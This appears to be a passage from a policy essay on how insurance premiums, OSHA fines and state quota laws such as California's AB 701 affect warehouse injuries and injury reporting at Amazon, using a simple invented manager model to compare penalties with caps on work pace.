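Z lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for bigger firms, whose claims depend less on luck. Suppose the standard premium just covers expected claims and an injury costs the insurer $20,000. A firm with a Z of 0.9 ends up paying $18,000 of that through its premiums, and a small shop with a Z of 0.1 pays $2,000. At a cent an item, these are penalty weights of 9 and 1, and neither would slow the invented manager down.

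Real employers do seem to respond to penalties, but it is hard to tell whether they prevent injuries or only claims. In *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (1985), John Ruser compared American states that paid different benefits. Higher benefits went with more reported injuries, probably in part because workers had more reason to claim. The increase was smaller in large firms whose premiums depended on their own claims. Those firms may have done more to improve safety, or more to keep claims down.

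Deaths are much harder to hide. *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi, 1989) estimated that the American rate of deaths at work would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation. This is good evidence that a price on injuries can save lives. It is weaker evidence that a price prevents strained shoulders, which develop slowly and are easier for an employer to blame on something else.

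In *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices* (2002), Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon asked Quebec firms how they managed safety and claims. Firms with experience-rated premiums put more effort into safety, and they also managed and contested claims more aggressively. So both explanations are probably true, and a study that counts only claims will overstate the gain in safety. A review by Emile Tompa and colleagues (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries.

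### Why early compensation laws had opposite effects

Before the workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, an injured American worker generally had to show that the employer had been negligent, and many got little or nothing. The new laws made employers pay for most injuries regardless of fault, so injuries became much more expensive for them. In *Liability for Industrial Accidents*, James Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery fell after states made the change.

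In *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), Price Fishback found the reverse in coal mining, where fatal accident rates rose under the new laws. His explanation was that miners worked in separate underground rooms, rarely saw a foreman, and were paid by the ton, so stopping to prop up the roof took time away from cutting coal. Close supervision would have been expensive, so mine operators found it cheaper to pay compensation than to prevent these accidents. The miners may also have taken more chances because their families would now receive more if they had an accident.

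Charging the employer therefore works best where the employer controls the danger. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine, but a miner chose how fast to work, as in Adam Smith's account of piece rates. A warehouse with quotas is more like the factory, because the employer sets the pace and can see every scan.

Fishback and Shawn Kantor (1995) also found, in *Did Workers Pay for the Passage of Workers' Compensation Laws?*, that wages fell in some dangerous jobs after benefits rose, mainly where workers had no union. Those workers paid for part of their own insurance, which is a fair complaint about who bore the cost. But even after wages have adjusted, an employer whose premiums rise and fall with its claims still saves money by preventing injuries.

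### Federal fines

Fines are a much smaller cost. The Senate HELP Committee staff reported in 2024 that the maximum federal fine for a serious safety violation was just over $16,000. The maximum for a willful or repeated violation is about ten times that. Over two years, OSHA proposed fines totaling less than $300,000 for more than 50 violations at Amazon.

OSHA doesn't fine by the injury, but its fines can be roughly converted to an amount per injury. If Amazon's 740,000 warehouse workers suffered six recordable injuries per 100 a year, that would be about 44,000 injuries, and fines of $150,000 a year would come to $3.40 per injury. Many of these workers are part-time, so the true number of injuries is lower, but even with half as many, the fine would be only about $7 per injury. If OSHA did charge $16,000 for every extra injury in the invented warehouse, the weight would be 8, and the manager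 would still pick 400.

The Senate staff want Congress to raise the maximum penalty for willful and repeated violations to $700,000. They also want employers to fix serious hazards while appealing citations. Under current law, a company that contests a citation can usually put off the repair, and the staff say Amazon contests most of its citations.

Fines nevertheless seem to work better than their size suggests. Tompa and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of safety enforcement and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, although the penalties are usually modest. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that injuries fell by 9.4% at workplaces that California's regulator had picked at random for inspection, compared with similar workplaces it had not picked (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job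 Loss*, 2012).

An inspector can find hazards that the employer overlooked and order repairs, so a visit does more than add a cost. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that when OSHA issued a press release about a large fine, nearby workplaces in the same industry later committed far fewer violations. The formula for λ leaves out these effects of inspections and publicity. But Amazon has had years of both, so it may learn less from another citation than a small factory would.

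### What reaches the injury log

The effect of a penalty on recorded injuries depends on who records them. Many Amazon warehouses have a first-aid unit called AMCARE. Federal rules list 14 treatments that count as first aid, including ice, heat and ordinary doses of non-prescription painkillers. An injury that needs only these treatments usually stays out of the official log, but it is logged if the worker sees a doctor and gets a prescription.

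At a warehouse near St. Louis, OSHA looked at injured workers who had gone back to AMCARE at least once. In 8% of these cases, the worker made ten or more visits, and workers in this group averaged 20 or 21 visits. Under OSHA's guidance, repeated treatment of the same injury is medical care, even if each visit involves only ice. In Florida, several workers told inspectors about a "21-day rule" that delayed referrals to a doctor. One safety specialist told the Senate staff that the job was to do everything possible to keep an injury from becoming recordable.

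Delays can also make injuries worse. In Castleton, New York, OSHA found that at least six workers with head injuries and four with back injuries had not received proper care (U.S. Department of Labor, *US Department of Labor finds Amazon failed*, 2023).

Some injuries that clearly belonged in the log were missing. The Castleton warehouse left out 11 in about six weeks. In December 2022, OSHA cited six Amazon warehouses in five states for failing to record injuries properly (*Federal safety inspections at six Amazon warehouse facilities*). By late 2024, the Senate HELP Committee staff had counted violations of recording rules at at least 20 Amazon sites since 2022.

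A Texas warehouse logged 476 injuries of all kinds in 2021 and 2022 and listed only 7%, or about 33, as recordable. Across Amazon's North American fulfillment centers in 2020, about a quarter of all injuries were recordable. At that share, the Texas warehouse would have had around 119. The difference of 86 may be injuries that should have been listed as recordable, but a site that carefully logs every small cut will also have a low share. OSHA thought the warehouse's official rate looked too low.

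Amazon calls the recording violations "one-off clerical errors" and denies that it discourages workers from reporting injuries or seeing outside doctors. It also says it logs every injury internally, however small, so most entries should not be recordable. That is a good reason not to treat the whole gap between the two counts as concealment, but it doesn't explain the 11 missing injuries in Castleton, which had needed more than first aid.

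The inspections can't show what share of injuries Amazon fails to record, because inspectors did not choose the warehouses at random and since 2017 OSHA has been able to cite only recording failures from the previous six months. The true share may be well below the one-half assumed in the invented example.

A higher penalty also gives the invented manager more reason to hide injuries. With λ at 25 and honest records, the manager's best score is 250, at 300 items an hour. If the clinic leaves out half of the injuries, the manager can run at 400 items an hour and score 300. Hiding injuries scores 50 points more than slowing down, so head office would have to make the manager lose more than 50 points for hiding them.

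### Light duty

An employer can also change which category an injury falls into. *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024) cites a National Employment Law Project analysis that found Amazon had 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon did not give the light-duty rate in its own safety report.

About 95% of Amazon's recorded injuries involved time off or changed duties. With a total rate of 6.5, subtracting the light-duty cases leaves roughly 1.1 lost-time injuries per 100 workers. The figure elsewhere was about 1.4, estimated by subtracting the 2023 light-duty rate from the 2024 rate for both kinds combined. Amazon may therefore look slightly safer than its competitors on lost-time injuries and three times as dangerous on light-duty ones. A penalty on lost-time injuries alone would miss more than four-fifths of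 Amazon's serious cases. It would need a weight of about 140 to have the same effect as a weight of 25 on all serious cases.

Insurance gives employers a reason to prefer light duty. In most states, the formula for experience rating counts only 30% of the cost of a claim that covers medical care but not lost wages. If treatment costs $5,000 and the worker stays at work on full pay, $1,500 counts toward the premium. If the worker goes home for a month, the full $5,000 counts, plus the wage payments. Fanger cites the Strategic Organizing Center, which suggested in 2023 that Amazon may be moving cases from lost time to light duty to save on compensation.

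However, light duty is often good for workers. *Modified Work and Return to Work* (Krause and colleagues, 1998), a review, found that injured people who were offered modified work returned to their jobs about twice as often as those who were not. A company that improved its light-duty program for this reason would also see lost-time injuries fall and light-duty injuries rise. We can't tell from the two rates which is happening at Amazon.

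One worker's case suggests that light duty doesn't always help. A 45-pound box hit Keith Williams, who worked at an Amazon warehouse in New York State, at the base of his neck. He spent two and a half months on computer tasks instead of recovering at home. When he went back to his usual work, he became too weak to lift a one-pound box, and his doctor told him he had never fully recovered. Amazon also limits light duty to 180 days, according to the Senate HELP Committee staff, after which many workers go on unpaid leave.

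Light duty that applies only on the day of an injury keeps the injury out of the log, because under federal rules a restriction that short doesn't make an injury recordable. A 2022 Amazon training slide appears to recommend using light duty this way. The slide doesn't give a reason, but the staff suspect the purpose was to lower the official rate.

### Limiting the pace instead

Amazon's computers register every scan, while its injury count depends on the judgment of clinics, managers and workers. A legal limit on the rate would use the number the firm measures best. The cap of 300 items an hour in the invented warehouse works even if nobody records an injury.

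Penalties and limits also respond differently when the work becomes safer. The invented manager would choose 300 items an hour, with 7 injuries, under any of three rules: a penalty of 25 points per injury, a limit of 7 injuries like the threshold in Project Soteria's program, or a cap of 300 on the rate. The table shows what happens if new equipment halves either the injuries that occur at any pace or the extra injuries that speed causes.

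| Rule | Injuries at any pace fall from 5 to 2.5 | Speed does half as much harm |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 25 points per injury | 300 items, 4.5 injuries | 400 items, 9 injuries |
| At most 7 injuries | 350 items, 7 injuries | about 340 items, 7 injuries |
| At most 300 items an hour | 300 items, 4.5 injuries | 300 items, 6 injuries |

Under the penalty, making speed less harmful raises injuries from 7 to 9. Each extra item now adds half as much to the manager's penalty, so the manager speeds up enough to more than offset the safety improvement. Under the cap, workers get the full benefit of every safety improvement, but the limit also stays at 300 when a faster pace might have become acceptable. Whoever sets the cap has to revise it as equipment changes.

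### California's quota law

California's AB 701 (California Legislature, *Warehouse distribution centers*, 2021) took effect in 2022 and was the first of several state laws on warehouse quotas. It forbids any quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom (including the walk there), or following safety law, but it sets no maximum rate. Time spent following safety rules counts as productive.

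The law also requires employers to give workers a written description of each quota and the possible punishment for missing it. Employers may not discipline anyone over a quota they haven't disclosed. A worker who thinks a quota has led to a violation can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. The law applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state.

These rules deal with several of the complaints that Amazon workers made to the Senate staff, such as write-ups over trips to the restroom. They do less to limit repetition. A picker can take every break, lift correctly and still make 3,000 picks in a shift. California has a safety rule on repetitive-motion injuries, but it generally applies only after doctors have diagnosed such injuries, within a year, in at least two people who do the same job.

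AB 701 does use injury rates to direct inspectors' attention. If a warehouse or employer has an injury rate at least 1.5 times the industry average, other agencies must notify the state labor commissioner, who then decides whether to investigate. The national average in 2023 was 4.8, which would put the threshold at 7.2. Amazon's overall rate of 6.5 is below that, partly because Amazon's own injuries raise the average. If the threshold were based only on other companies' warehouses, where the rate was 3.7, it would be about 5.6, and Amazon would exceed it. Individual Amazon sites can still exceed 7.2. Minnesota's later law sets the threshold at 1.3 times the average, or about 6.2, which Amazon's overall rate would exceed.

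### How California has enforced it

In the law's first year, the state received 168 reports of violations, according to the *AB 701 LEGISLATIVE REPORT* from the California Labor Commissioner's Office. Of these, 93 alleged that a quota prevented workers from following safety standards and 87 that it kept them from using the bathroom. The office wrote to 1,105 employers to ask about their quotas, and 361 replied. Inspectors visited 654 others. The law called for data on quotas at warehouses with high injury rates, which might have helped show whether fast sites were more dangerous, but the office did not have it in time for the report.

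California issued its first large fines between September 2023 and June 2024, when it fined five companies a total of $7.8 million, according to Warehouse Worker Resource Center figures reported in Athrappully (2024). All of the fines were for failing to give workers written descriptions of their quotas, not for setting quotas too high.

Amazon's share was $5,901,700, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* attributes 46,697 of them to a warehouse in Moreno Valley and 12,320 to one in Redlands. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the violations ran from October 20, 2023 to March 9, 2024 (about 20 weeks) and affected nearly 3,000 workers. The fine was therefore about $100 per affected worker per week.

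For a worker on $23 an hour, $100 is about a tenth of a full week's pay, so this penalty is substantial where it applies. But Amazon could avoid it by giving workers the quota in writing, without slowing anyone down.

Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon appealed. Amazon argued that it didn't need a quota system because it evaluated workers against their peers, according to Insurance Journal. The labor commissioner replied that peer evaluation was just the kind of system the law was meant to prevent (California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024)).

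The wording of the law gives some support to each side. It defines a quota as a required speed or number of tasks, within a period no longer than a shift, that workers can be punished for missing. Amazon's weekly ranking sets no such number in advance. But workers can still lose their jobs over it, and not knowing what speed is fast enough may add to the pressure. One Moreno Valley worker said she was written up for missing her target by one point, though she had never known what the target was. No decision on the appeal seems to have been reported.

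### Other states and the federal settlement

New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon passed similar quota laws between 2022 and 2024. New York went further with the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, which the governor signed during a strike at Amazon in December 2024 (Caribbean American Weekly, *Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act Signed Into Law in NY*). The act requires employers to run programs to prevent strains and repetitive-motion injuries (People's World, writing about the bill before it was signed). Employers must therefore look for harmful jobs before people get hurt, but the act doesn't set a maximum work rate either.

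There is no federal quota law. A bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in May 2024 would ban employers from using quotas to rank workers against each other, which would settle the dispute over Amazon's peer evaluation. It would also require OSHA to write an ergonomics standard. OSHA issued one in 2000, but Congress and President George W. Bush repealed it the next year, and the agency can't issue a similar one without Congress's permission.

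OSHA has had to rely on employers' general duty to provide a safe workplace. In January 2023, it cited Amazon under that duty for ergonomic hazards at warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York (U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities*). Two weeks later, it did the same at three more warehouses in Colorado, Idaho and New York (OSHA's *US Department of Labor finds Amazon exposed workers to unsafe conditions* (2023)).

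In December 2024, Amazon and the Labor Department settled the ergonomics cases, which by then covered ten warehouses. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and to assess and reduce ergonomic risks across its US warehouses, and the department withdrew all but one of the citations. The payment is tiny, but the commitment covers hundreds of buildings that OSHA had never inspected. It deals with equipment, training and job design, and does not cap the hourly work rate.

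New York's laws are being tested at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers. The union there says that Amazon has sidestepped the state's quota law and ignored its injury-reduction law. In October 2026, a coalition asked the state to investigate, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). Open Society Foundations, which supports the union's campaign, reports in *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* that the state's labor department opened an investigation in early November. The state has not yet announced findings.

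### Do limits on workload reduce injuries?

No published study seems to have measured whether quota laws reduced injuries in California or anywhere else. Comparing injury rates before and after 2022 would not be enough to tell, because Amazon's rate fell nationwide, including in states without such a law.

Hospitals offer better evidence about limits on workload. Since 2004, California has set a maximum number of patients per nurse. *California's Nurse-to-Patient Ratio Law and Occupational Injury* (Paul Leigh and colleagues, 2015) compares nurses' injuries there with those in other states. It estimates that after the law took effect, the injury rate in California was about a third lower than it would have been without the law. Other changes in California's hospitals may explain some of the difference. The study is still relevant to warehouses because nurses, like pickers, often hurt their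 backs and shoulders, and because the law set a number that an inspector could check.

To protect workers, a limit has to apply to each worker's pace rather than to total output. In a study for the US Department of Agriculture, Carisa Harris-Adamson and colleagues (2025) found that 81% of the workers they assessed at poultry plants with faster processing lines were at high risk of musculoskeletal disorders. Line speed was a poor predictor of that risk because some plants had added workers as they sped up, but the number of pieces each worker handled per minute predicted it well. A cap on a warehouse's total output could likewise fail to protect workers if the firm cut staff, since those who remained would each have more to do. Project Elderwand's limit of 1,940 picks a shift applied to each picker, so cutting staff would not have got around it.
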